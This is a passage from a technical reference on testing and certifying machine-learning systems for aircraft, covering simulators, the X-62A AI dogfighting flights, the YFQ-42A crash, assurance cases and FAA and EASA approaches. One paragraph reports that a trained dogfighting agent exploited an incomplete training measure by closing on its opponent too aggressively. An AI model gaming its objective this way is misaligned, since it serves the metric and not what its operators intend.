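A simulator can predict the average distance accurately and still underestimate how often the drone will break the limit. Suppose it predicts that the drone will pass the mast at 60 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, but in flight the average is 59 metres and the standard deviation is 12. If the distances follow a normal curve, the simulator predicts that 0.6% of runs will break the 50-metre limit, while the flights suggest about 23%. A dozen flights would give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they would be enough to show that the simulated gusts or sensor errors were too mild.

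Developers often adjust a simulator until it matches the flight data they already have. They then need data from other flights to test it, for the same reason they need a separate test set for a network. The guidebook also recommends using simulators that the government owns and the developer doesn't control, and running the exact flight software on them where possible. Using that software can limit the number of runs, since some decision software works only in real time and loses realism when testers speed it up.

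The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. A simulator can extend the evidence from flight tests only in conditions where its results agree with theirs.

### Choosing flight points and taking small steps

A flight that is certain to succeed or certain to fail provides little evidence, so the guidebook suggests using expensive tests for conditions where the outcome is uncertain. This is good advice once the team trusts its simulator. Before then, a few easy flights are still worthwhile, because an unexpected result on one means the simulator's predictions for harder flights are unsafe to use.

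The drone might first pass the mast at 200 metres in light wind, then at 150 and 100, before the team tries stronger winds. Changing one thing at a time makes a surprise easier to explain. Before each flight, the team should write down the result it expects and how far the actual result can differ before testing stops. Without this rule, the team may be tempted to explain away a small disagreement, which could become much larger in the next test.

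Testers can also try the software on a series of aircraft. The guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics, then using small drones such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then a crewed fighter adapted for tests, and finally the intended aircraft. Each stage exposes the software to more realistic motion, but a result from a slow, light drone may not hold for a fast jet.

After a software change, the team has to decide which tests to repeat. Retraining a network may alter its behaviour in conditions unrelated to the intended improvement, so the cautious choice is to rerun all the simulated tests and repeat a fixed selection of flights.

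### Machine learning in the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. It became the main test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that uses dogfighting, or close-range air combat, to develop AI pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI agents learned through "billions" of simulations rather than from records of human fights.

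In August 2020, the best agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) cites the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the early simulations had no rules to stop the agents from exceeding the aircraft's structural limits. Engineers added these rules shortly before the live flights. The simulated victory is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would have performed in a real aircraft subject to those limits.

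The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and a second programme that practised combat beyond visual range. All opponents were simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron said the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". ACE had planned to use smaller aircraft before a full-sized jet, but skipped that stage to save a year or more. It could do this because the X-62A already had well-tested safeguards and a human pilot on board.

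*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports a total of 21 flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) dates those flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the first dogfights against a crewed F-16. But Overt Defense places all 21 before the dogfights, so it is unclear how many involved a real opponent.

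The software changes, which average nearly 5,000 lines per flight, matter more than this discrepancy. If one unchanged program had made 21 independent flights without a failure, the team could have claimed with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 13% per flight. The record doesn't support even that claim for any single version, because the program kept changing and four organisations supplied different agents for the first ACE flights.

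### How the team kept the X-62A safe

The aircraft's system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This is run-time assurance with a person as part of the fallback. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven" but said every test was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally.

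The team added limits for each exercise. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes "knock-it-off" conditions that ended an engagement, such as descending below 10,000 feet. The dogfights also became harder in stages. Kohler reports that the agents progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, or just over a second apart if that was their combined closing speed.

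During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. That is encouraging, but the switch is separate from the automatic trips, and Kohler doesn't say how many times those took over. A useful test report would list every trip, the limit involved and what the agent was trying to do. The results of the dogfights are also classified, so outsiders can't compare the agents' performance with the simulators' predictions.

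Shield AI publicly acknowledges that simulation and flight do not match one to one. It also describes an agent that closed on its opponent too aggressively to take a gunshot, so engineers added a rule to its training about closing in. The agent did well by the measure it was trained on, but experienced pilots could see that the measure was incomplete. More simulated fights using the same measure would only have reinforced the habit.

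A larger gap is in testing the agents' perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A flights did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested how the agents chose manoeuvres much more than how they interpreted what was outside the aircraft. They provide little evidence about how well a camera-based system would detect a fuel truck on a runway.

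Later work tried to make agents less dependent on an exact simulator. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, test pilot students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles and then flew them on the X-62A. Aerospace America reports that the training used simplified simulations with randomised conditions. An agent trained on many slightly different versions of an aircraft is less likely to rely on a detail that the simulator gets wrong. Lockheed Martin, quoted by The Aviationist (2026), said its engineers could develop and test updates in hours. Fast updates help developers learn, but each one creates a version with almost no flight record.

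Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft in May 2024. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The flight was a show of confidence, but a single flight adds almost nothing to the statistical evidence.

### The uncrewed YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A

The Air Force's next test aircraft have no safety pilot on board. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A and Anduril built the YFQ-44A, both prototypes of uncrewed fighters that will accompany crewed ones. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October.

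On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported no injuries and announced a pause in flight tests. The company and the Air Force investigated together. Six weeks later, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) described the aircraft as a total loss and attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Defense One (2026) reports that technical authorities endorsed the corrected software before flights resumed.

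*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the company's president said the fault was in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. An autopilot keeps an aircraft stable and on course, whereas mission autonomy determines where it goes and what it does. The crash shows that an error in the more conventional software beneath the AI can cause the loss of an autonomous aircraft. It is not evidence that AI pilots are unsafe, because nothing in the published cause involves a learned model.

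A scenario space for such an aircraft should therefore include loading errors as well as weather and traffic. The simulator also needs its own value for the aircraft's weight. If it uses the weight the autopilot calculated, both will contain the same error and the simulated take-off will look normal. Testers can avoid this by setting the true weight and centre of gravity separately from the autopilot's figures. They can then increase the difference until control begins to degrade. General Atomics has not said whether it ran simulations this way before the crash.

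The X-62A and the YFQ-42A also limit the harm from a failed test in different ways. The X-62A carries a pilot who can take over, while the YFQ-42A flies with no one aboard and people kept away from its path. The YFQ-42A's approach protected everyone on 6 April but could not save the aircraft, and an airline carrying passengers could not use it.

### What the US studies and guidebooks recommend

The Air Force commissioned the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study these problems. Their 2023 report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, attributes the service's safety and performance to 75 years of disciplined testing. According to Federal News Network, the study found that the Air Force did not have the processes or infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons, partly because it had built its test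 ranges for physical systems.

The study mainly recommends investment. Blatt (2023), in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*, lists governance, workforce, research, digital infrastructure, test processes, experimentation and tailored standards, and the study calls for immediate and sustained spending. The X-62A's software was already changing rapidly when the study appeared, which supports its concern, because an organisation that can update an agent within hours needs a way to evaluate the update almost as quickly.

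The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) stated that comprehensive testing was no longer feasible for many AI components. It attributed this to unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, opaque models, very large numbers of parameters and dependence on training data. Frequent configuration changes make testing harder still, because testers cannot safely assume that results from one version apply to the next.

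The February guidebook calls for test teams to join a project at the start, and for mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. It also calls for requirements that are testable in principle and for which the team can build a practical test programme. "The drone shall avoid all obstacles" does not qualify, since nobody could test every obstacle. The team could instead write "The drone shall pass within 50 metres of a mast on no more than 1% of flights in winds up to 25 knots". Testing this would take 299 independent flights or simulated runs, which the team can justify.

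The September guidebook, on autonomous systems, adds the cycle of large and small tests described above. It also recommends recording the software's internal data so that testers can tell whether a bad manoeuvre came from a faulty sensor, a poor decision or a coding error. With 21 flights, a team can learn far more from these records than from pass-or-fail results alone.

Both guidebooks are advisory. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more force because it assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In these tests, military users try a system under realistic conditions.

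### What civil aviation can borrow

Most of the methods also work well for civil aircraft. A manufacturer can define a scenario space, search it for failures, compare the spread of simulator results with that of real flights, and work up to difficult conditions in steps. The X-62A also provides good evidence that a team can test unproven software in flight at ordinary levels of risk if independent limits and a trained pilot protect the aircraft. A company testing an automatic landing system could therefore gather data on real approaches long before the system was ready for approval.

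The military flights don't prove that a civil system is reliable. Kohler writes that they proved non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. That is fair for protected test flights, but there were far too few flights to show it for passenger service. The taxiway sign detector discussed earlier would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, even though its failure would be only minor. Daedalean's non-military tests with the FAA had the same weakness, with only 18 landing approaches.

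Test pilots also have protections that airline crews lack. They know that the software may fail at any moment, watch for failures throughout a short flight, and sit in ejection seats. An airline crew may have watched the same software work perfectly for a thousand hours, and so may be slower to notice a failure. A civil applicant that relies on the crew to intervene would have to measure how quickly ordinary pilots notice a failure, and the X-62A flights don't provide that measurement.

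Military and civil authorities also accept risk differently. The US military approves its own aircraft and may decide that a mission justifies a danger to its crews, while civil authorities protect passengers and people on the ground who have not chosen to accept such a danger. The September guidebook allows weaker evidence for certification when the aircraft carries a validated monitor, but a civil applicant still has to negotiate that reduction for each project.

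The guidebook doesn't cover commercial systems, automation of tasks on human-operated aircraft, or decision aids that take no physical action. These are close to the low-risk advisory functions that civil authorities want to start with. A manufacturer of a runway warning system could still use the guidebook's statistics and test sequence, but it would need its own evidence about what pilots do when the warning is wrong.

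## Making the case for approval

A manufacturer asking for approval may have test scores, proofs about the network, an analysis of the monitor and flight records. None of these alone shows that the aircraft is safe. Test scores apply to one version of the model, proofs cover the rules that engineers chose, and flight records cover the conditions on those days. The manufacturer has to explain how the evidence combines and why it is enough for the intended use.

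An assurance case sets out this explanation in writing. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) quotes a definition of it as "a reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. Its top-level claim rests on premises that together would make the claim true, and each premise has its own evidence.

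### How an assurance case works

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its neural-network fuel gauge misleads the crew by more than 2% of tank capacity on no more than one flight in 1,000. Four premises could support this:

1. The network made no error of that size on 3,000 test flights.
2. The test flights were independent of one another and typical of flights in service.
3. The installed network gives the same readings as the tested one.
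4. Outside its ODD, the gauge shows "no reading" instead of a figure.

The flight records may be perfect evidence for the first premise, but the argument fails if all 3,000 flights took place in summer. A reviewer is more likely to notice this if the second premise is stated than if it is left implicit in a test report.

Doubts also accumulate. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each premise, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%:

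P(all four hold) ≥ 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80

With 20 such premises, the lower limit is zero. A longer argument is therefore not necessarily a stronger one.

DO-178C also rests on an argument, but much of it is unstated, as Rushby found when he worked out the purposes of MC/DC. That matters little to an applicant who follows the standard as written. But an applicant with a neural network has to replace structural coverage and traceability, so it needs to explain what those methods achieved and how their replacements achieve the same thing.

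The people who write an assurance case want its claim to be true and may collect only evidence that supports it. Reviewers can counter this by looking for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument that looks sound might fail. According to a July 2026 report that GE researchers wrote for the FAA, Späth and colleagues used defeaters in 2025 to test arguments about three machine-learning systems. Other researchers have worked on the structure of the argument. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, lists AMLAS, which builds a safety case for a machine-learning component in stages, and Assurance 2.0, which aims to make the links between claims and evidence stricter.

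### Intent, correctness and innocuity

An applicant still has to decide what to claim. In 2016 the FAA launched an initiative to find a minimum set of properties that would justify approving any product that had them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the three Overarching Properties the initiative had produced by 2019. The cockpit landing warning from the start of this reference could fail each of them in a different way.

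| Property | What the applicant must show | How the landing warning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is correct and complete for what people need | The requirement says 500 feet, but the crew of a fast aircraft needs the warning at 800 |
| Correctness | The product does what the specification says in foreseeable operating conditions | A programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so the warning stays silent when only the gear is up |
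| Innocuity | Nothing in the product beyond what the specification requires has an unacceptable effect on safety | A switch left over from bench tests can silence the warning in flight |

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) calls the third property "acceptability" and sums it up as doing no wrong.

The properties describe a finished product, so in principle they apply no matter how developers built it. But they don't specify how much evidence is enough. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes them as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance and states that engineers are expected to refine them for each kind of system. They also have no official force yet. Tan notes that the report presenting them is not FAA guidance, although the FAA and NASA are considering them as the basis for an alternative means of compliance.

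Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network because an unwanted response, such as one to wet tarmac, does not come from a separate piece of code that a reviewer could find and remove.

### A cruise altitude adviser at DAL D

The machine-learning function that Collins Aerospace took through the FAA's process was about the easiest case it could find. The Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. It is DAL D because a wrong suggestion has little effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that a compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation.

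Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, told a 2025 conference panel that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that the work with the FAA took more than a year. Collins froze the network after training.

The company began with a white paper for the FAA, which covered:

- the network's structure, its intended use and its ODD
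- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings
- test results on accuracy, reliability and the other requirements for the function

The two sides then settled the means of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA uses for certification questions that its existing guidance does not answer. An issue paper records the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and eventually the agreed answer. Issue paper SP06883WI-Q covers the network version of Recommended Cruise Level under several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

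The FAA thereby accepted that evidence about data, training and test performance could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules for this function. Although the network was only a small part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements. An approved issue paper settles only the method, so the manufacturer still has to produce the evidence and obtain approval for the equipment. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA has approved equipment containing the network. They also give no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the agreed criteria were.

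Recommended Cruise Level is a useful precedent for other networks that imitate a known calculation. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test case, so Collins could test the network on as many cases as it liked without labelling any by hand. A network that looks for vehicles in camera pictures has no such algorithm to check it against. The precedent is also less useful for functions in which a single wrong output is dangerous.

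### A runway alignment system at DAL A

The GE researchers chose a far harder case. They had already written arguments for a DAL D system and wanted to see whether the same approach would work at DAL A. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway as it slows down after touchdown. It might be used if the pilots are incapacitated. The researchers consider one version that a person can override and another with no human supervision.

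Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, an input filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a frozen network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the runway. The flight management system compares the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

The team used an existing public set of flight simulator pictures, taken from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B on one runway in four lighting conditions. The set has 179,327 training pictures and 26,396 test pictures. The network is tiny because its original developers wanted to analyse it with the proof tool Marabou. They cropped each picture, shrank it to 128 by 256 greyscale pixels, divided it into 128 squares and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square. The network's input is these 128 averages.

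The developers trained four networks, each on one kind of light, and a fifth on all four kinds. The scores below are mean squared errors, with the errors for distance and heading added together, so lower is better.

| Test pictures | Network trained on all four | Network trained on that light only | Worst network trained on other light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 | 69.6 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 | 71.1 |
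| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 | 103.4 |

The last column shows how badly a network can perform in conditions missing from its training data. Training on all four kinds of light helps a lot, and the combined network beats the night-only network at night. But its night score is four to six times worse than its daytime scores. If the estimates are in metres and degrees and nearly all the night error is in distance, the typical night error is about 4 metres. Collins's taxiing studies, by comparison, involved keeping an aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline.

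These scores fall far short of the evidence needed for DAL A. They are averages, whereas a catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. They also come from one simulated runway, and all the pictures come from a camera on the right wing, although the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The researchers use the network to find out what an argument for such a system would have to contain, and do not present it as ready to fly.

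### From hazards to requirements

The hazard assessment works downwards from the aircraft to the network.

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole alignment system | Loss of steering; incorrect steering |
| The three perception units together | Loss of steering data; hazardously misleading data |
| One network | Wrong answer after a slight distortion of the picture; no answer because the filter rejects an unfamiliar picture |

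The team rates all six as catastrophic and says the list is incomplete. It counts any network behaviour that can contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if the network is working as well as anyone could expect. This includes a wrong answer to an ordinary picture the network has never seen, which every trained model sometimes gives and a machine-learning engineer might consider normal. This is the right choice, because a wrong answer does the same harm to the aircraft whether or not the network is working as well as expected.

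The team then wrote sample requirements to deal with these conditions. One requires the training data to include all known variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions, apart from deliberate attacks. Another requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three perception units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

The second requirement still leaves room for failure. If two networks make the same mistake, they agree with each other and no announcement follows. This is a serious possibility if all three learned from the same pictures. The requirement also does not specify the length of a cycle. At 70 knots, an aircraft covers 36 metres in ten cycles at a rate of ten cycles a second, but 360 metres at one cycle a second. With a heading error of 3°, it would drift about 2 metres sideways in the first case and 19 in the second.

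Even a prompt announcement may not be enough, because the aircraft must then stop relying on the steering data, and the hazard assessment rates the loss of that data as catastrophic too. A pilot might be able to take over in the supervised version, but the version without a pilot needs another way to steer, which the sample requirements do not provide.

The sample requirement for the perception units is also too weak. The units must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but the requirement sets no limit on the error and omits the distance from the centreline. A network could meet it with an answer that is 20° wrong. The requirements are only illustrations, but an argument for intent would fail if an applicant submitted them in this form.

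### The three arguments and what they leave unproved

The team wrote one argument for each Overarching Property, all about the software component that contains the filter and the network.

The intent argument must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. It also covers the training data, because they serve as low-level requirements. The data must match the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples. The component must not operate outside the intended conditions.

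To show that the component is correct, the applicant has to show that its training was sound and that it meets its requirements on a separate set of data. The team calls this qualification data and wants the network's developers never to see it. The network is tested twice, once after training and again after installation on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. In this argument, engineers can connect measurements such as accuracy and stability to the requirements, and through them to the hazards.

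The innocuity argument avoids the problem that a network has no separate parts to inspect. The applicant lists every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then shows that a requirement deals with each one. In their earlier DAL D work, the researchers relied on requirements for the component itself. They found this insufficient at DAL A because the network cannot detect its own wrong answer to an ordinary picture, so they allowed requirements on later equipment, such as the flight management system's disagreement check.

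If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect, whatever that part does. The logic is valid, but the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the list of failure conditions is complete for such a system in the real world. The innocuity argument therefore requires engineers to anticipate how the network might fail instead of inspecting it. This is progress because safety engineers have long experience of anticipating failures, although it falls short of proof.

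The arguments also depend on equipment outside the component. For example, the software that shrinks the pictures must work identically during training, testing and flight. Suppose a bright painted line fills 16 of the 256 pixels in a square and the tarmac around it is 30% as bright. Averaging the 16 brightest pixels gives the line's full brightness, but averaging all 256 gives only 34% of it, and the line almost disappears. The team assumes that the manufacturer will verify this software, and the flight management system's response to disagreement, under DO-178C or with separate Overarching Properties arguments.

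The researchers end with questions that an applicant would have to answer before using the arguments:

- How can the input filter recognise an abnormal picture when the possible pictures are so varied?
- How can engineers put a failure probability on a network, as they do for a sensor?
- How can they test whether a data set represents complicated operating conditions?
- How can they detect a network's failures in flight?
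- Can the arguments take account of explanations of how the network works?

The report gives no evidence that the premises hold for the runway system, and the FAA published it without adopting it as policy. It is best read as a template for an assurance case. Its main value is that it shows engineers exactly what evidence is missing, which is the evidence that matters most at DAL A.

### Applications first or guidance first

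The FAA starts with individual applications and expects general standards to follow, while EASA has taken the opposite approach. Current US rules for aircraft systems mostly specify results, requiring that equipment perform its intended function and not create an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects those rules to be adequate for learned AI and uses issue papers to settle what evidence each project needs. It doubts that one guideline could define the right evidence for every use of AI.

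EASA began with general guidance, publishing concept papers that set out objectives for data, training, explanation and human factors. It applies these objectives to early projects through special conditions and certification review items. A special condition is an extra rule that an authority writes for a product with a new feature that existing rules do not cover. A certification review item records how the authority and the applicant resolve a question, much like an issue paper.

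| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Real projects | General objectives |
| Tool for an early project | Issue paper | Special condition or certification review item |
| Advantage for an applicant | Evidence that fits the function | Expectations known in advance |
| Risk for an applicant | Uncertainty about what the authority will accept | Objectives that nobody yet knows how to meet |

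The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods discourages companies from bringing products to market. An applicant that wants to follow Collins can learn only what Collins and the FAA choose to disclose. An applicant to EASA can read the objectives before it starts, but may find one that it cannot meet using current theory, as with generalisation bounds for large networks.

A manufacturer that sells aircraft in both the United States and the EU may have to do the approval work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could make machine learning uneconomic. They want the two authorities to run joint pilot projects, publish more of their issue papers and review items for common uses, and recognise each other's findings under their existing safety agreement. Until then, they advise companies to develop components that can meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter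 on each point.

The usual solution would be a shared standard like DO-178C, which both authorities accept for ordinary software. The draft ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to be the equivalent for machine learning. EASA wants the final version in time for its own AI rules, and insists that it cover air traffic management as well as aircraft and draw on experience from a wide range of projects. The FAA has a more fundamental objection.

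### Judging the process or the product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. A company could plan its data collection, record every experiment, pass every audit and still produce a poor network. The FAA therefore wants requirements for the six characteristics described earlier, such as expected error and sensitivity, and evidence that the installed system meets them.

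Ford takes a similar view. "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance", he told the conference, arguing that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. Standards that focus on the product, such as a limit on missed vehicles, may also last longer than a process written for supervised learning, which has to change when developers adopt a different method.

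Process evidence is still necessary because the validity of a test result can depend on facts that cannot be discovered by examining the product. Suppose two companies submit identical networks with identical scores on 3,000 test pictures. One company used the pictures once, after it had finished training. The other tested 100 networks on them and submitted the best. The second company's score is probably too optimistic, but only its development records would show this.

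Records also help engineers find the cause of a fault and confirm that the installed model is the one they tested. The GE team's arguments support keeping records because two of the three have premises about the training data or process, even though the Overarching Properties describe a product.

EASA and the FAA are closer in practice than they appear from their dispute. EASA's objectives include performance, generalisation and stability, and Collins's white paper for the FAA described how Collins collected its data and trained the network. The two authorities differ mainly over which kind of evidence should count more.

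The evidence needed for approval should depend on the DAL. For a function whose failure would be minor, testing can support the safety claim directly, and process records mainly show that the test was fair. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, no practical test is long enough, so the applicant has to rely more on evidence of how the team did its work. Decades of service suggest that a rigorous process produces safe conventional software, but there is almost no comparable record for learning assurance.

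### What the authorities have approved

The clearest result so far is the FAA's acceptance of a means of compliance for Recommended Cruise Level at DAL D. The best-known candidate for an approved product is a traffic detection system from Daedalean, the company that tested landing guidance with the FAA. The system's network detects other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. The aeroplane version, developed with the US avionics company Avidyne, is called PilotEye, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista.

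The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne hoped for FAA certification that year. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) later gave the target as early 2025. AIN (2025) reported in June that DAL C was the goal for both versions, that the authorities had completed two of their four audits, and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of the year. In October, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

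Daedalean also applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, so that it could install Ailumina Vista in small helicopters. According to AIN (2025), the company said both authorities were willing to treat the project as a test case for machine learning.

EASA's expectations also changed. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first approval might go to a system that warns of runway overruns, followed by one for traffic detection, both within 12 months. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a later estimate from Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, that an AI-based traffic detection system might receive its certificate early in 2026.

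There is no clear public evidence that EASA or the FAA has approved the system. Ryan mentions no approved airborne system in his September 2026 account of EASA's AI work. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from July 2026, describes both authorities as still developing guidance and says that AI faces certification challenges in safety-critical roles. An approval may have attracted little attention, but the available evidence doesn't justify assuming that one exists. If either authority approved the system as planned, it did so at DAL C and for a function that only assists a pilot.

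Machine learning, in a looser sense, has already helped design some certified equipment. The FAA's 2024 roadmap cites ACAS X, the newer family of collision avoidance systems, whose standards use risk models produced through machine learning. The aircraft carries the results as tables that engineers can check entry by entry, so ACAS X is not a precedent for putting a trained network on board.

### Why DAL A and B are still excluded

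EASA will not yet accept a machine learning constituent that contains DAL A or B items, and the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 could not agree on guidance for those levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA takes this position because there is little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it at these levels.

The runway alignment system shows how large the gap is. For simplicity, treat its limit as one catastrophic failure in a billion landings, and suppose that the system fails whenever at least two of its three networks are wrong. If their errors are independent and each network is wrong with probability p, then

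3p² ≤ 10⁻⁹, so p ≤ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

Each network would need an error rate of no more than one in 55,000 landings. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 164,000 independent landings without an error. A large simulation programme might provide that many, if its images were realistic enough.

The networks' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Even at that low error rate, if a shared cause accounted for more than about one in 18,000 of each network's errors, it would exceed the allowance by itself. No practical test could confirm such a small share. The applicant would need a convincing argument that the three networks have almost no weaknesses in common, which would be hard to make for networks trained on similar pictures of the same runway.

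Neither conventional DAL A software nor a trained network has a measured failure rate. Conventional software is approved on the evidence of its requirements, traceability and structural coverage instead, but there is no accepted equivalent for a trained network.

Designers often lower the assurance level of a complicated item by adding an independent backup or monitor. For EASA, being part of a larger system is not currently enough to lower a network's level, so the network has to meet the full requirements of its assigned level. Tan cites work by Bloomfield and Rushby that supports a more flexible approach, in which a strongly assured guard makes up for weak assurance of the network. This could allow networks to be approved for more critical functions, but the applicant would have to show that the guard catches the network's errors, and for camera functions that is often as hard as verifying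 the network.

The exclusion is probably too broad for a few small networks. If engineers can compare every output from a network with a complete table of correct answers, that network may be easier to verify at DAL A than a camera system is at DAL C. A limit based only on the severity of failure does not account for this difference. The limit is still sensible for now, because nobody has yet completed an assurance case for a DAL A network with evidence for every premise.

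Experience with more critical functions may come first from small drones. The FAA's roadmap suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on such aircraft even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, because society accepts more risk there than on a passenger flight. A company could then gather thousands of hours with a network that controls the aircraft, under assurance requirements it can already meet. Those hours would give authorities some of the operating experience they lack, though they would not prove that the network was safe enough for an airliner.

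## Monitoring and updating the software in service

A neural network that detects vehicles on the runway is approved based on tests of one frozen model in the conditions its developers expected. The aircraft may then fly for 30 years. In that time, airports install new lights, ground crews buy trucks of a different shape, camera lenses get scratched and airlines open routes to places with different weather. Engineers call this gradual change in the model's inputs drift, and it can raise the error rate even though the model stays the same.

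Drift can push a network's error rate above its limit even if every flight stays inside the ODD. The earlier network missed one vehicle in 25 in fog and none in clear air. It met its limit of one miss in 1,000 because only 2% of approaches were in fog. If a change of routes raises that share to 3%, the network misses 1.2 vehicles per 1,000 and exceeds the limit. EASA notes in its concept paper that such error figures are averages and that applicants should take this into account.

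Aircraft in service also meet rare conditions that did not occur in testing. A condition that occurs on one flight in 100,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 approaches, but a fleet of 500 aircraft, each making five flights a day, will meet it about nine times a year. If the manufacturer retrains the network to fix problems found in service, the old model's flight record no longer applies directly to the new one.

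The FAA would deal with changes in operating conditions as it does for conventional systems, through its programme for continued operational safety. EASA wants additional measures, called continuous safety assessment, in which the manufacturer uses data from service to check that the assumptions behind the approval still hold. According to CAPA, EASA's AI programme manager said the traffic detection system then nearing approval would undergo this assessment once in service.

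### What to record

EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data.

| Use | Who needs the data | What the data must show | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily safety management | The airline | Whether crews use the system safely and whether corrective actions work | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The manufacturer | Drift, unexpected behaviour and worsening performance | Not needed |
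| Accident investigation | Official investigators | The sequence of inputs, outputs and crew actions | Needed |

Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts. For each deviation from expected behaviour, EASA wants a record of the time, nature and severity, along with the inputs and outputs during the event and, if possible, before it. The record should also include the model's version number, because without it engineers may mix reports about different models.

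A camera produces too much data to keep it all. Daedalean's 12.3-megapixel landing camera took about 520 pictures per approach, or 6.4 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. The system could hold recent pictures in temporary memory and save them when the crew reports a fault, the network's confidence drops or another sensor disagrees. It should also save a random sample of ordinary approaches for people to check, because only that sample can show how often the network misses something, such as a truck, without triggering a recording.

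### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

EASA wants the system to check both the range and the distribution of its inputs. A range check can work on a single flight, for example by rejecting a sensor reading that is too high. A distribution check compares inputs from many flights with the conditions assumed at approval.

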